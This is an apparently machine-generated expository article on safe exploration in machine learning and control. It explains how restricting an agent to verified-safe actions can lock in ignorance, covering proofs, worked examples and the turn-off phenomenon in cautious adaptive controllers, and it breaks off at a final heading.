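# Can cautious oversight keep an AI system permanently ignorant of safe options?

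## What it means to allow only actions verified as safe

Safe exploration is the field of machine learning that studies how systems can learn from their own actions when some of those actions could do serious harm. Ordinary learning algorithms use trial and error. This works in a video game, where a bad move loses a few points and the next game starts afresh, but not where an error can be irreversible, permanently removing options the system had before. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful.

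A strict remedy is to let the system take only actions that somebody has already verified as safe. If the verification is sound, this rule prevents the harm. But the system learns from the results of its actions, so restricting its actions also restricts its evidence. If the evidence from permitted actions can never show that any other action is safe, the permitted set stops growing, and harmless options stay forbidden however long the system runs.

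In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) worked on choosing stimulation patterns for electrodes implanted near the spinal cords of injured patients. Some patterns aid rehabilitation and some cause pain, and for most of them nobody knows in advance what they will do. The program that picks the patterns is the agent. The overseer is the person, rule or program that decides which actions the agent may take. In the clinic, the overseer might be a physician or a piece of software. It can also be a group. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) suggests that a community could jointly expand the set of solutions it fully accepts, adding a solution after it has behaved well for a period of use.

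The true safe set consists of all the actions that would cause no unacceptable harm. Nobody can look this set up, so the overseer relies on a model class, the set of descriptions of the world that it considers possible. Each description assigns an amount of harm to every action. Evidence rules out some descriptions, and the verified safe set consists of the actions that are safe under every description that remains.

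Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, put this in symbols. Let f(a) be a number that is zero or less when action a is safe. Call the true function f*, and let F be the set of candidate functions that the evidence so far has not excluded. Then:

- true safe set = {a : f*(a) ≤ 0}
- verified safe set = {a : f(a) ≤ 0 for every f in F}

If the candidate set F includes f*, every verified action is safe, because the check covers every candidate, including f*. If F does not include f*, this guarantee does not hold. Noisy evidence never excludes a candidate with complete certainty, so in practice "every candidate" means every candidate that remains plausible at a chosen level of confidence.

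Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate the same rule for an AI overseer with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote could overrule that member, so to be sure of not underestimating the danger, the chair has to go by whichever member predicts the most harm.

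### Why the evidence comes from inside the set

Under this rule, the set of verified actions and the evidence depend on each other. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, describe a loop in which a larger permitted zone yields more data, more data yield a more accurate model, and a more accurate model allows a larger zone. To start the loop, the overseer needs at least one action it has reason to trust. According to As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, such a starting set might come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

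For the zone to keep growing, the overseer must also learn about actions outside it from data collected inside it. Yang and colleagues prove that once the zone is as large as the current model allows, it can grow only if the overseer rules out some possibility about an action outside it. This requires something in the model class that connects actions inside and outside the zone, for example a limit on how sharply effects can differ between similar actions. If there is no such connection, or the overseer has already learned all it can from it, the zone stops growing. Yang and colleagues note that the resulting zone may be smaller than the one a perfect model would permit.

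That resting point is lock-in, where some safe actions remain unverified and no permitted action can produce the evidence needed to verify any of them.

### A worked example

Suppose an action has a size u, such as a dose or a voltage, and causes harm θu. The overseer accepts harm of up to 1. The true value of θ is 0.2, so every size up to 5 is safe, but neither the agent nor the overseer knows this. Which sizes the overseer allows depends on what it assumes about θ.

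**(a) θ could be arbitrarily large.** For any positive size the agent proposes, some value of θ makes it unacceptable. For example, u = 0.01 is unacceptable if θ is above 100. Only u = 0 passes the check. But doing nothing causes harm of θ × 0 = 0 for every θ, so even after a million rounds at u = 0, the readings are equally likely under all the overseer's models. The overseer therefore rules out none of them, and sizes up to 5 remain forbidden.

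Sridharan and Yoo give a version of this in which the unknown is bounded but the learner still gets stuck. An action is a point in space, and it is safe if its inner product with an unknown vector is zero or less. The vector has length at most 1, and the only action known to be safe is the origin. Half of the space is in fact safe, but every point other than the origin is unsafe under some candidate vector, and staying at the origin reveals nothing about which candidate is right. Bounding the vector's length does not help because the inner product at the origin is already zero, the highest value allowed, so even a tiny step could be unsafe. Sridharan and Yoo use the example to show that good learning methods and a simple model class are not enough if the starting set is too poor, and then prove a more general theorem about safe sets that cannot expand.

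**(b) θ is at most 1.** Now u = 1 passes, since its harm cannot exceed 1, and a trial at u = 1 gives a reading that depends on θ. Say that the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the overseer takes as its upper bound the estimate of θ plus two standard errors. Suppose too that the estimate settles close to 0.2. After 100 trials at size 1 the bound has come down to 0.3, which verifies sizes up to 3.3. Larger actions are more informative, because the same noise now blurs a larger effect: another 28 trials at size 3.3 cut the bound to 0.25 and verify sizes up to 4. Had the agent stayed at size 1, reaching that point would have taken 400 trials. A further thousand trials at size 4 bring the limit to about 4.8. It keeps approaching 5 and never quite arrives, since the bound stays a little above the truth. (An algorithm that rechecks its bounds after every trial needs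 wider margins than these, which lengthens the process without changing its shape.)

Sridharan and Yoo prove a similar result for many dimensions. Their learner knows from the start that every action within distance b of the origin is safe. It picks its preferred action and shrinks it until it falls inside the verified set. Taking this smaller action still teaches it about the constraint. Over T rounds, the learner's total shortfall against the best safe action grows roughly in proportion to √T/b, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The guarantee weakens as b gets smaller, and at b = 0 the learner is in case (a).

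Before any trials, the overseer already assumed that θ is at most 1. If that assumption is wrong, the harm is immediate. For example, if θ is actually 3, the first trial at size 1 causes three times the acceptable harm.

**(c) There is a second type of action.** Its size is v and its harm is φv, where φ could be arbitrarily large. However precisely the overseer learns θ from the first type, it learns nothing about φ, so every v above zero stays forbidden. Once it has learned all it can from the first type, the overseer is locked in. Its permitted set may look generous, but a whole category of actions is missing.

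Sridharan and Yoo state the general point for a finite list of actions: if all the remaining models agree about every permitted action, no permitted action can help narrow them down. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) concludes from a similar puzzle, which it calls "Heaven or Hell", that any meaningful guarantee requires an additional assumption. In case (c), an assumption linking the two types would be enough. For example, if the overseer knew that φ is at most twice θ, lowering the bound on θ to 0.25 would also verify the second type up to v = 2.

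### Slow learning and permanent ignorance

Cases (a) and (b) can look alike to an observer for a long time. In Sui and colleagues' method, the safe set can stay the same for several rounds because it expands only when enough evidence has built up. They add that overly conservative confidence bounds slow their algorithm considerably. An overseer who sees no growth after a hundred trials therefore cannot tell from that alone whether to wait.

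Whether the ignorance is permanent depends on how the remaining models compare. Take a forbidden action, one remaining model under which it is safe, and the remaining models under which it is harmful. If some permitted action would produce different readings under the safe model and each of the harmful ones, repeated trials can eventually separate them, so the ignorance is temporary, though slow to lift. If one of the harmful models matches the safe one on every permitted action, and further permissions will not change that, no amount of data will help. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful.

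Both kinds of ignorance can occur in one system. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove that their method learns, in finite time and up to a tolerance limited by the noise, all the safe ways of controlling a machine that connect to the ones it started with. It cannot learn safe policies that are separated from these by unsafe ones. For example, a drug might be harmless up to a dose of 5, harmful between 5 and 7, and harmless again from 7 to 9. If the overseer knows only that similar doses have similar effects, it can eventually verify doses close to 5, but it can never verify those from 7 to 9.

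A permitted set can also stop growing because the agent never tries the actions that would expand it. In case (b), an agent rewarded for keeping u small would stay at 0 and learn nothing, although it is allowed to try size 1. This is not lock-in, because a permitted action would let the set grow again, but the agent has no reason to take it. Probing means acting partly in order to learn, at some immediate loss or risk. Control engineers use the term dual control for choosing actions based on both their results and the information they provide. As and colleagues argue that a safe learner has to explore to expand its safe set as well as to find reward. They warn that safety filters, programs that replace an unsafe action with a safe one before the agent carries it out, can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration" when nothing else directs the learning.

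### What the agent knows and what the overseer knows

The verified safe set depends on the overseer's models and evidence, and the agent may know more than the overseer does. Suppose that in case (a) the agent has trained in an excellent simulator and has a precise, correct estimate that θ is 0.2. If the overseer cannot check the simulator, its own range for θ stays as wide as before, and it still permits only u = 0. To permit more, the overseer needs evidence that it has grounds to accept, which a more capable agent does not by itself provide.

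A toy experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows that an overseer's settings alone can cause excess caution. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and an "explosion" ended the run whenever a reward exceeded a threshold. A separate guardrail blocked any action whose estimated probability of harm was too high. The researchers kept the agent's rule for choosing actions fixed and varied how many theories one of the guardrails they tested took into account. When it counted even quite implausible theories, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little reward. If it rejected all ten actions, the run ended and produced no more evidence.

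Conversely, a senior doctor may know that a treatment is safe when the program she supervises does not. The program is then barred from using the treatment only because nobody has passed that knowledge on, which she can do by demonstrating the treatment. Sometimes a single system is both overseer and overseen. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes an agent that applies the cautious rule to itself by planning for the worst case over a set of world-models.

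### The main answers

Researchers have responded to the problem in four ways. The first is to expand the set of allowed actions in certified steps. Sui and colleagues start from a few trusted actions and add similar ones whose safety follows from a limit on how fast outcomes can change between actions. The second is to let the agent learn from someone else. Plaut and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only from its own attempts, so they let it consult a mentor. The third is to accept some ignorance. The case for this draws on *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), in which Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that, under an assumption about its surroundings, an agent that explores enough to become optimal in any computable environment will end up destroyed or incapacitated. The fourth is to allow a limited risk. In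 *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), Liu, Zhou and colleagues show that total violations can be kept bounded when no strictly safe policy is known. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (2020) instead allows a fixed number of failures in jumps beyond the known safe area.

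## Proof that a verified safe set can stop growing

The small examples above don't show whether a better learner could have avoided getting stuck. Sridharan and Yoo prove that in some problems no learner can avoid it, no matter how well it chooses its trials or how long it runs. Yang and colleagues study machines whose actions also affect what they can safely do next, and use simulations to measure how much of the true safe set a cautious learner reaches.

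### Two sets of actions

In the problem that Sridharan and Yoo study, a learner picks an action in each of T rounds and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, which measures how badly the action served its purpose. Loss is separate from safety, since a harmless treatment can still be useless. After each round the learner sees the loss every action would have caused, but it gets a noisy safety reading only for the action it took. It may therefore know exactly how well a forbidden action would have worked without knowing whether that action is safe. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best safe action. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

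Let F_t be the candidate functions that still fit the readings well enough in round t. Sridharan and Yoo call the verified safe set for that round the pessimistic set, P_t. They set beside it an optimistic set, which holds everything that might still be safe:

O_t = {a : f(a) ≤ 0 for at least one f in F_t}

As long as F_t contains the true function f*, the true safe set lies between the two.

Their algorithm asks an ordinary learning routine, one that pays no attention to the safety problem, to recommend an action from O_t. It then substitutes an action from P_t. The substitute may bring a higher loss, but it may also teach the learner something. To measure how much, they use the width of an action, which is the largest difference between the values that any two remaining candidates assign to it. An action of zero width teaches nothing. The trade-off in each round is then

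V = (loss of the substitute) − (loss of the recommended action) − κ × (width of the substitute)

where κ is the amount of loss the learner will accept per unit of width. The learner picks the substitute that makes V smallest.

An always-safe algorithm can provably keep its regret below the sum of three terms: the total of V over all rounds, κ times a limit on how much there is to learn, and the regret of the ordinary learning routine. The second term's limit depends on the eluder dimension of the model class, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's value could still surprise a learner who knew the values of all the earlier ones. For linear functions in d dimensions, the eluder dimension is about d log(1/ε), where ε is the smallest error that counts as a surprise.

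### A set that cannot grow

If V stays positive in the long run, this bound is useless, and Sridharan and Yoo show that the fault does not lie with their algorithm. Under conditions given below, there is then a set P*, containing the starting set, with three properties:

1. Every action in P* is safe.
2. Let F* be the candidates that agree with f* on all of P*. Every action outside P* is harmful under at least one function in F*.
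3. The best action in P* has a loss at least c higher than the best safe action, where c is greater than zero.

So even perfect knowledge of P* would not verify any further action. This is a loss only because of the gap c. If the best safe action were inside P*, the set could still stop growing, but the learner would lose nothing.

Suppose a pump has three settings: low, medium and high. The overseer already trusts low and medium, and it considers only two functions possible. Both assign −0.5 to low and medium. One assigns −0.2 to high, which would make it safe, and the other assigns +0.2, which would make it harmful. High is in fact safe. The losses are 0.7 on low, 0.5 on medium and 0.2 on high. Low and medium have zero width, so V is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for every κ. P* consists of low and medium, and c is 0.3. After 1,000 rounds the learner has lost at least 300 more than an operator who used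 high throughout, even though the model class has only two functions and an eluder dimension of at most 1.

To prove that every always-safe learner loses at least c per round, we can let the learner start with P*. This can only help it, because P* contains its original starting set. It must choose its first action from P*, so its first reading concerns an action in P*. Any number of such readings can reveal at most the exact value of f* throughout P*, which rules out no member of F*.

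Now suppose that at some point the learner would try an action a outside P*. Some function g in F* makes a harmful. Because g matches f* on everything tried so far, the readings would have followed the same distribution if g had been the truth. The learner would then have been just as likely to try a, and would have caused harm. A learner that guarantees safety therefore cannot try a. It stays inside P*, and after T rounds its regret is at least Tc. (The guarantee allows a small probability of failure, and the conclusion holds up to that probability.)

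The full theorem is Theorem 4.7 in the 2024 version and Theorem 4.4 in the version published in 2025. It assumes that the learner's circumstances do not change between rounds, that each action has a fixed loss, that the noise in the readings is standard normal, and that the eluder dimension is finite at every ε. It also assumes that every harmful action has exactly the same loss as the best safe one. Without this last condition, V could stay positive merely because some harmful action had a lower loss than any safe one. Under these assumptions, if the long-run average of V stays above zero for some positive κ, no algorithm that respects the constraint in every round with high probability can have regret that grows more slowly than T.

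Sridharan and Yoo find P* by considering a learner that always tries the permitted action with the greatest width, and taking the union of all the verified sets it ever reaches. A finite eluder dimension limits how often the width can be large, so this learner can estimate f* on the union to any desired precision. The argument holds only in the limit, so it doesn't give a number of rounds after which an overseer may conclude that growth has ended.

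Such a number would be hard to give, as a small change to the pump example shows. Suppose the two candidates differ by 0.01 on medium. With standard normal noise, two standard errors shrink to 0.01 after 40,000 trials, and at about that point the learner can begin to tell the candidates apart and verify high. The learner is now very slow rather than locked in, but an observer would see no difference for the first few thousand rounds. For finite lists of actions, Sridharan and Yoo prove a regret bound that includes a term growing as 1/Δ. Here Δ is the separation between candidates that at least one permitted action is guaranteed to provide while the optimistic and pessimistic sets still differ.

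### Starting from a point or from a ball

In the earlier linear case that starts from the zero action alone, the set containing only zero already has the three properties of P*. Suppose actions lie within distance 1 of the origin, f* has length 1, and an action's loss is its inner product with f*. The best safe action is then −f*, and taking the zero action instead adds 1 to the loss in every round.

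The result changes when the constraint has slack at the origin, meaning that an action is safe if its inner product with f* is at most some b > 0. The starting set is then a ball of radius b, and the learner shrinks each recommended action into the verified set, as described earlier. Sridharan and Yoo prove that it never has to multiply the action by less than b/(b + Δ), where Δ is now the width of the recommended action. If b and Δ are both 1, the learner never has to shrink the action by more than half.

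The learner gives up little where the candidates nearly agree, but may give up a lot where they disagree widely. Because linear functions scale with the action, the candidates still disagree about the smaller action, in proportion to its size. The loss added by shrinking is therefore at most (a constant/b) times the width of the action actually taken. If κ equals that ratio, V is zero or less in every round. This gives the regret of roughly √T/b mentioned earlier, which also grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The best previous result for this setting grew as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson et al., 2025) also improved on the earlier rate at about the same time.

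*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) shows that a verified safe set can sometimes grow from a single starting point. In its example, the state is a pair of numbers that must both stay between 1 and 3. An unknown 2 × 2 matrix turns each state into the next. Its diagonal entries lie between 1 and 2, and its other entries lie between 0 and 1. In the worst case, (x, y) leads to (2x + y, x + 2y), so (1, 1) is the only starting state that passes the safety check.

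When the learner tries (1, 1), the system moves to (1, 2). The first coordinate can be 1 only if the top row of the matrix is (1, 0), and the second shows that the bottom row adds up to 2. Now (2, 1) also passes, because it leads to (2, 2 + p), where p is the unknown bottom-left entry and is at most 1. The result reveals p, so two trials determine the whole system. Unlike the zero action, (1, 1) is informative because different matrices send it to different places.

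For linear systems with exact measurements, Ahmadi and colleagues also give a test for whether safe learning is possible. Safe learning here means fully identifying the matrix, which is a stricter standard than verifying every safe state. At each step, their algorithm computes which states are safe under every matrix not yet ruled out and looks for one that is not a linear combination of states already tried. If there is none, no safe trial can add information, and the algorithm declares safe learning impossible. They prove that it does so exactly when safe learning is impossible. In all 100 randomly generated systems with four-dimensional states, the algorithm identified the matrix in four trials. Those systems resemble the ball more than the point, since the ranges allowed for the matrix entries made every state close enough to the origin safe from the start.

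### Tolerating a small total violation

Much of the difficulty disappears if the overseer asks only that violations stay small in total. Sridharan and Yoo prove this in their Lemma 4.4. The learner now takes the recommended action straight from the optimistic set, without a substitute. Its regret is that of the ordinary learning routine, and V drops out altogether. For any α above zero, the total violation is at most

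αT + 20RE/α

where R limits the total squared error of the routine that predicts the constraint, and E is the eluder dimension at scale α. For linear constraints, the best choice of α makes this grow roughly as √T, so the average violation per round goes to zero. The result covers even the learner that starts from the zero action alone.

It works because every action in the optimistic set is safe under some remaining candidate f. If an action a in this set is harmful, f*(a) is above zero and f(a) is not, so they differ by at least the size of the harm. Serious harm can therefore occur only where the candidates disagree widely, which is also where a trial is most informative.

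In the original pump example, the candidates differ by 0.4 at high, so about 25 trials reduce two standard errors to that difference. If high is harmful, those trials cause a total violation of about 5. If high is safe, they do no harm and end a loss of 0.3 per round that would otherwise continue forever.

The lemma limits the sum of the violations, but a single violation can still be as large as the remaining candidates allow. If that violation causes irreversible harm, a good average afterwards does not undo it.

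### Why growth needs a link to the outside

In the problems of Sridharan and Yoo, an action in one round leaves the later options untouched. For a vehicle it does not. Accelerating may be harmless now and leave the car where every next action ends in a crash. Yang and colleagues therefore judge pairs, each consisting of a state and an action. Their uncertain model assigns to each pair a set of possible next states, and they require that the true next state always be among them. A feasible zone is a set of pairs that meets two conditions:

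- every state in the zone satisfies the safety constraint;
- from every pair in the zone, each next state that the model allows is one for which the zone also contains an action.

The second condition keeps the machine out of states where it has no safe action left. For problems of this kind, the verified safe set is the largest feasible zone under the current model.

Their method runs the loop between zone and model described earlier, each time computing the largest zone the current model allows. The simulated machines are deterministic, so one trial of a pair shows where it leads. For pairs outside the zone, the method rules out any next state that conflicts with what it has observed inside. Yang and colleagues prove that the sets of possible next states never grow and the zones never shrink, and that on a finite grid the process ends after finitely many steps. They call the end point an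 equilibrium, meaning that the zone is the largest the model allows and the model is the most precise that exploring the zone can produce.

Growing the zone requires ruling out some possibility outside it. Suppose a zone is the largest possible under the old model, and a new model allows a larger one. Then the new model must rule out a next state that the old model allowed for some pair outside the old zone. Otherwise the additional pairs would have passed under the old model too, and the old zone would not have been the largest. Because all the observations come from inside the zone, ruling out that next state requires an assumption that connects what happens inside the zone to what happens outside it.

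Yang and colleagues use Lipschitz continuity, which means that the next states of two state-action pairs are never further apart than L times the distance between the pairs. Suppose L is 2 and an explored pair leads to position 4. An unexplored pair at distance 1 must then lead to a position between 2 and 6. If the machine has to stay between 1 and 7, and the zone already contains an action for each position from 2 to 6, the new pair is verified as safe. If L were 4, the range would be 0 to 8, which exceeds the machine's limits, so the same observation could not verify the new pair.

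They conclude that the safe set needs some form of continuity to grow. Their argument supports the broader claim that growth needs some link between what is inside the set and what is outside it. Smoothness is one such link, and linearity was another in the 2 × 2 matrix example. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020), the learner starts with a list of analogies between state-action pairs, each with a limit on how much the pairs' effects can differ. It can then learn about a possibly dangerous pair by trying a safe one that resembles it.

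Whatever the link, some uncertainty about the outside usually remains at equilibrium, which is why the zone can stay smaller than the true one.

### How much of the zone the learner reaches

Yang and colleagues ran their method on three simulated tasks, all on discrete grids. In the double integrator, the action changes the speed of an object on a line, and both position and speed must stay within limits. The pendulum has similar limits on its angle and angular speed. The unicycle moves forward at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle. For each pair of state and action, the initial model allowed all next states within a certain radius of the true one. For the double integrator and the pendulum, the model was also exact in a small region around the rest position. The researchers then compared the final zone with the largest zone a perfect model would permit.

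| Task | Assumed L | Region known exactly at the start | Iterations | Share of the true zone reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 1.73 (true value) | standard | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 1.90 | standard | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 2.00 | standard | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator | 1.73 | smaller | 2 | 0.44% |
| Pendulum | 3.00 | standard | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum | 4.00 | standard | 1 | 8.55% |
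| Pendulum | 3.00 | larger | 7 | 62.71% |
| Unicycle | 3.00 | none | 10 | 95.78% |

The method expanded the zones without violating a constraint, but growth can fail abruptly. For the double integrator, raising the assumed L from 1.90 to 2.00 cut the share of the zone reached from all of it to about a hundredth. Each expansion supplies the data for the next, so if an assumption is slightly too weak to support the early steps, the later ones can't happen either. General vagueness in the initial model mattered less in this task. When the radius of possible next states was increased from 2 to 10, the method still reached the whole zone, in 11 iterations instead of 8. For the pendulum, however, increasing the radius from 3 to 4 reduced the share reached from 52% to 10%.

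Some of the shortfall may come from approximation rather than lock-in. Finding the sharpest model is computationally intractable in general, so Yang and colleagues used a faster method that can keep possibilities that the data already rule out. They say the missing half of the pendulum's zone may be due to this approximation or to a real limit on what safe exploration can reach. The same uncertainty applies to the other low figures.

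The simulations also made the learner's task easier, because the researchers built the initial models around the true dynamics. An overseer of a real machine has to choose L without knowing the true dynamics. Yang and colleagues advise starting with a value that is too high and lowering it until a reasonable zone appears, though never below the true value. But the overseer can't tell from a halt in growth whether L is too high or the zone is complete. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating L from recorded data, but there may be steeper changes that the data doesn't include.

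### What the proofs take for granted

Both results depend on banning violations in every round. Lemma 4.4 shows how much follows from that ban alone. Proposals to allow a limited risk relax the ban.

The proof also assumes that the learner has only its starting knowledge and the readings from its own actions. If a trusted operator ran the pump on high and passed on the results, the learner could rule out the harmful candidate, and lock-in would end. Proposals for learning about actions without trying them use this kind of outside information.

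The model class has to contain the truth, and it stays fixed. An overseer can always end lock-in by removing candidates. In the pump example, removing the function that gives high a value of +0.2 verifies high without any new observation. Whether this is safe depends entirely on the grounds for removing it. Anyone who wants to widen the safe set in certified steps needs a model class narrow enough to connect known actions with unknown ones, and has to defend that choice. However, Yang and colleagues point out that a model that misses the true dynamics still keeps the machine safe if its worst case is at least as bad as what really happens.

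People who favor keeping some ignorance can accept all of these assumptions and the proofs, and still argue that trying to recover a loss of c per round is not always worth the risk.

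## How a cautious controller stops gathering information

A learner can also stop learning when nobody forbids it anything. Control engineers know this from machines that estimate their own characteristics while they run. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described the underlying conflict in papers from 1960 and 1961. An input steers the machine, and the machine's response shows how it works, but the input that steers best now may reveal very little. Feldbaum proposed dual control to address this, and Rantzer, in *Dual Control Revisited*, credits him with the principle that control should be "probing as well as directing".

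In Rantzer's example, an antenna has to point at a target. The controller can work out from the signal strength how far off the antenna is, but not in which direction. Moving the antenna either way would reveal the direction, but might make reception worse at first. A controller designed to optimize only the next moment's reception has no basis for choosing left or right.

Probing isn't always worthwhile. Suppose a controller knows exactly how a heater warms a room, but has only a noisy thermometer. It can subtract the heater's known effect from each reading, so its temperature estimate is equally accurate whatever the heater does. If the penalty is the squared error, the best policy is to act as if the current estimate were true, which is called certainty equivalence. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts a classical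 theorem that, for linear systems with squared penalties, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if inputs don't affect the accuracy of the estimates. The "only if" half later turned out to be wrong, because certainty equivalence is sometimes optimal even when inputs affect that accuracy.

The difficulty arises when the controller does not know the effect of its own input. Rantzer (2026) points out in *Minimax optimal dual control* that nobody can study that effect without using the input.

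### Three ways to set a dial

Suppose an operator turns an unlabeled dial to a setting u, and the output is

y = bu + noise

The operator wants y to equal a target w but doesn't know b, which is negative if the dial works in reverse. The operator's current estimate of b is b̂, with variance p. The noise has variance σ².

A certainty-equivalent controller sets u = w/b̂, which would hit the target on average if b̂ were correct. A cautious controller takes the uncertainty into account. For any setting u, it expects a squared error of

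(b̂u − w)² + pu² + σ²

The first term is the miss that would occur if the estimate were right. The second is there because a larger input also multiplies the error in the estimate. The third is noise, which the controller can't change. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives b̂(b̂u − w) + pu = 0, and therefore

u = b̂w/(b̂² + p)

This is the cautious law, which reduces to w/b̂ when p is zero and shrinks the input toward zero as p grows. A dual controller would also count the value of the information it gains from the reading, so it might choose a larger input than the cautious controller.

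Caution corrects a fault in certainty-equivalent controllers. Klenske and Hennig (2015) note in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that these controllers often overshoot badly at the start, when their estimates are poor. Sternby (1978) writes in *Turn-off Reduction for the Cautious Regulator* that the cautious rule is easy to derive and seems to work well in many cases, but has one serious drawback.

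### Turn-off

To see the drawback, suppose the target and the noise variance are both 1, the estimate b̂ is 0.2, and its variance p is 1. The cautious input is 0.2/1.04, or about 0.19. Its expected squared error is 1.96, barely better than the 2.00 the operator would get by leaving the dial at zero.

A reading taken at input u changes the variance from p to p/(1 + pu²), when the noise variance is 1. A small u therefore barely reduces p. Now suppose that b drifts, as it might in a machine that wears, and that the drift adds 0.1 to the variance after each step. Holding b̂ at 0.2, the first three steps are:

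| Step | Variance before | Cautious input | Variance after the reading | Variance after the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.18 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.17 | 1.09 | 1.19 |

Greater uncertainty leads to a smaller input, which yields less information and makes the controller more uncertain still. After 100 steps the variance would be about 7 and the input about 0.03. The input would keep shrinking because, under the cautious law, a reading can reduce the variance by at most b̂²w²/σ², which is 0.04 in this example, while the drift adds 0.1 at each step.

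Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971) is an early report on it. From outside, a controller that has turned off looks like one that has determined the dial is useless, when it has only stopped testing it.

The certainty-equivalent controller avoids turn-off in this example. Its input is 1/0.2 = 5, and a single reading cuts the variance to 0.04, or 0.14 after the drift. But its expected squared error for that step is 26. If b is 1.2, one standard deviation above the estimate, the output will be near 6 instead of 1.

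### Drift, constant parameters and escape

If b is constant, the variance only falls. Each reading reduces it a little, which makes the next input a little larger, so learning speeds up. With b̂ held at 0.2, the cautious controller needs about 15 readings to halve its variance. This is why Ritschel (2026), in the lecture *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, recommends cautious control for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, but not for time-varying systems in general.

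Learning can still stall when the parameters are constant. If b̂ is 0.02 instead of 0.2, each reading removes at most 0.0004 from the variance, and halving the variance takes more than 1,250 readings. If b̂ is zero, the cautious input is zero too, and the controller never learns anything. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) describes a similar case, in which the controller starts out undecided between two possibilities and every input has an expected effect of zero while it remains undecided. A controller that ignored the value of learning would do nothing for the whole run, and so would learn nothing. Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis (1985), in *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon*, studied turn-off in a simplified helicopter vibration model with constant unknown parameters.

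The table above held the estimate b̂ fixed, but in reality every reading changes it, and this can end turn-off. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies the same dial-like model. In its formulas, each reading moves the estimate by a random step whose variance equals the reduction in the estimate's variance, p. The first cautious reading reduces p by 0.036, so the step has a standard deviation of 0.19, nearly as large as the estimate.

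If the estimate moves up by one standard deviation, to 0.39, the next input is 0.32. That input removes about 0.105 from the variance, slightly more than the drift adds, and the controller starts to recover. If the estimate moves down by the same amount, to 0.01, the next input is also about 0.01, and the reading gives the controller almost no information.

Whether turn-off lasts or noise restarts the learning depends, in the long run, on the size of the target, w, relative to the noise, σ. Close to zero, each reading multiplies the estimate by roughly 1 + (w/σ)z, where z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. With w/σ = 1, a draw of 1 doubles the estimate and a draw of −0.9 cuts it to a tenth, which takes more than three doublings to undo. On average, the logarithm of the estimate's size falls by about 0.2 per step, so a tiny estimate tends to shrink further and turn-off can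 last indefinitely. With a target three times as large, the logarithm rises by about 0.5 per step, and noise usually restarts the learning.

### Putting a value on information

The cautious law looks only one step ahead. A reading is useful only for later decisions, so a controller that ignores them gives information no value. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, calls whatever such a controller learns "accidental" rather than deliberate.

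The Bellman equation, the basic equation of dynamic programming, includes the later decisions. Let J(b̂, p) be the lowest total cost a controller can expect from now on, given its current estimate and variance. Then

J(b̂, p) = the minimum over u of [expected squared error now + expected J(next b̂, next p)]

The input appears in both parts. It determines the error now and, through the reading, what the controller will believe next. The last step has no second part, so the best final input is the cautious one.

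The trap at b̂ = 0 shows how the equation works. Let p, w and σ² all be 1, let b be constant, and leave out the noise term, which is the same for every input. A controller that stays at zero has a squared error of 1 in every step. A trial at u = 1 raises the expected error in that step to 2, but it also halves the variance p and moves the estimate away from zero by a random amount. After that, a cautious controller's expected error is p/(b̂² + p), which averages about 0.66 over the possible readings. The trial therefore adds 1 to the expected error in its own step and reduces it by about 0.34 in each later step, so three later steps are enough to make up for it.

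More generally, a trial of size u adds u² to the loss and, if u is small, reduces the loss in each later step by slightly less than u². No trial is worth making when only one step remains after it, but a small one is when two remain. The right amount of probing therefore depends on how long the controller can use what it learns.

Wang and colleagues give a formula for the value of a small reduction in variance:

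value per unit of variance removed = ∂J/∂p − ½ ∂²J/∂b̂²

The first term is what the controller gains by being more certain. The second accounts for the movement of the estimate. In the trap, the first term is zero for a controller with one decision left, because that controller would leave the dial at zero for any p. All of the value therefore comes from the second term, which reflects the chance that the reading will give the controller a reason to act. Information can also have no value, as in another of their examples, where uncertainty raises future costs only when the variance is above a threshold. Once the variance has fallen to that threshold, further probing is pointless.

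### Why exact solutions are rare

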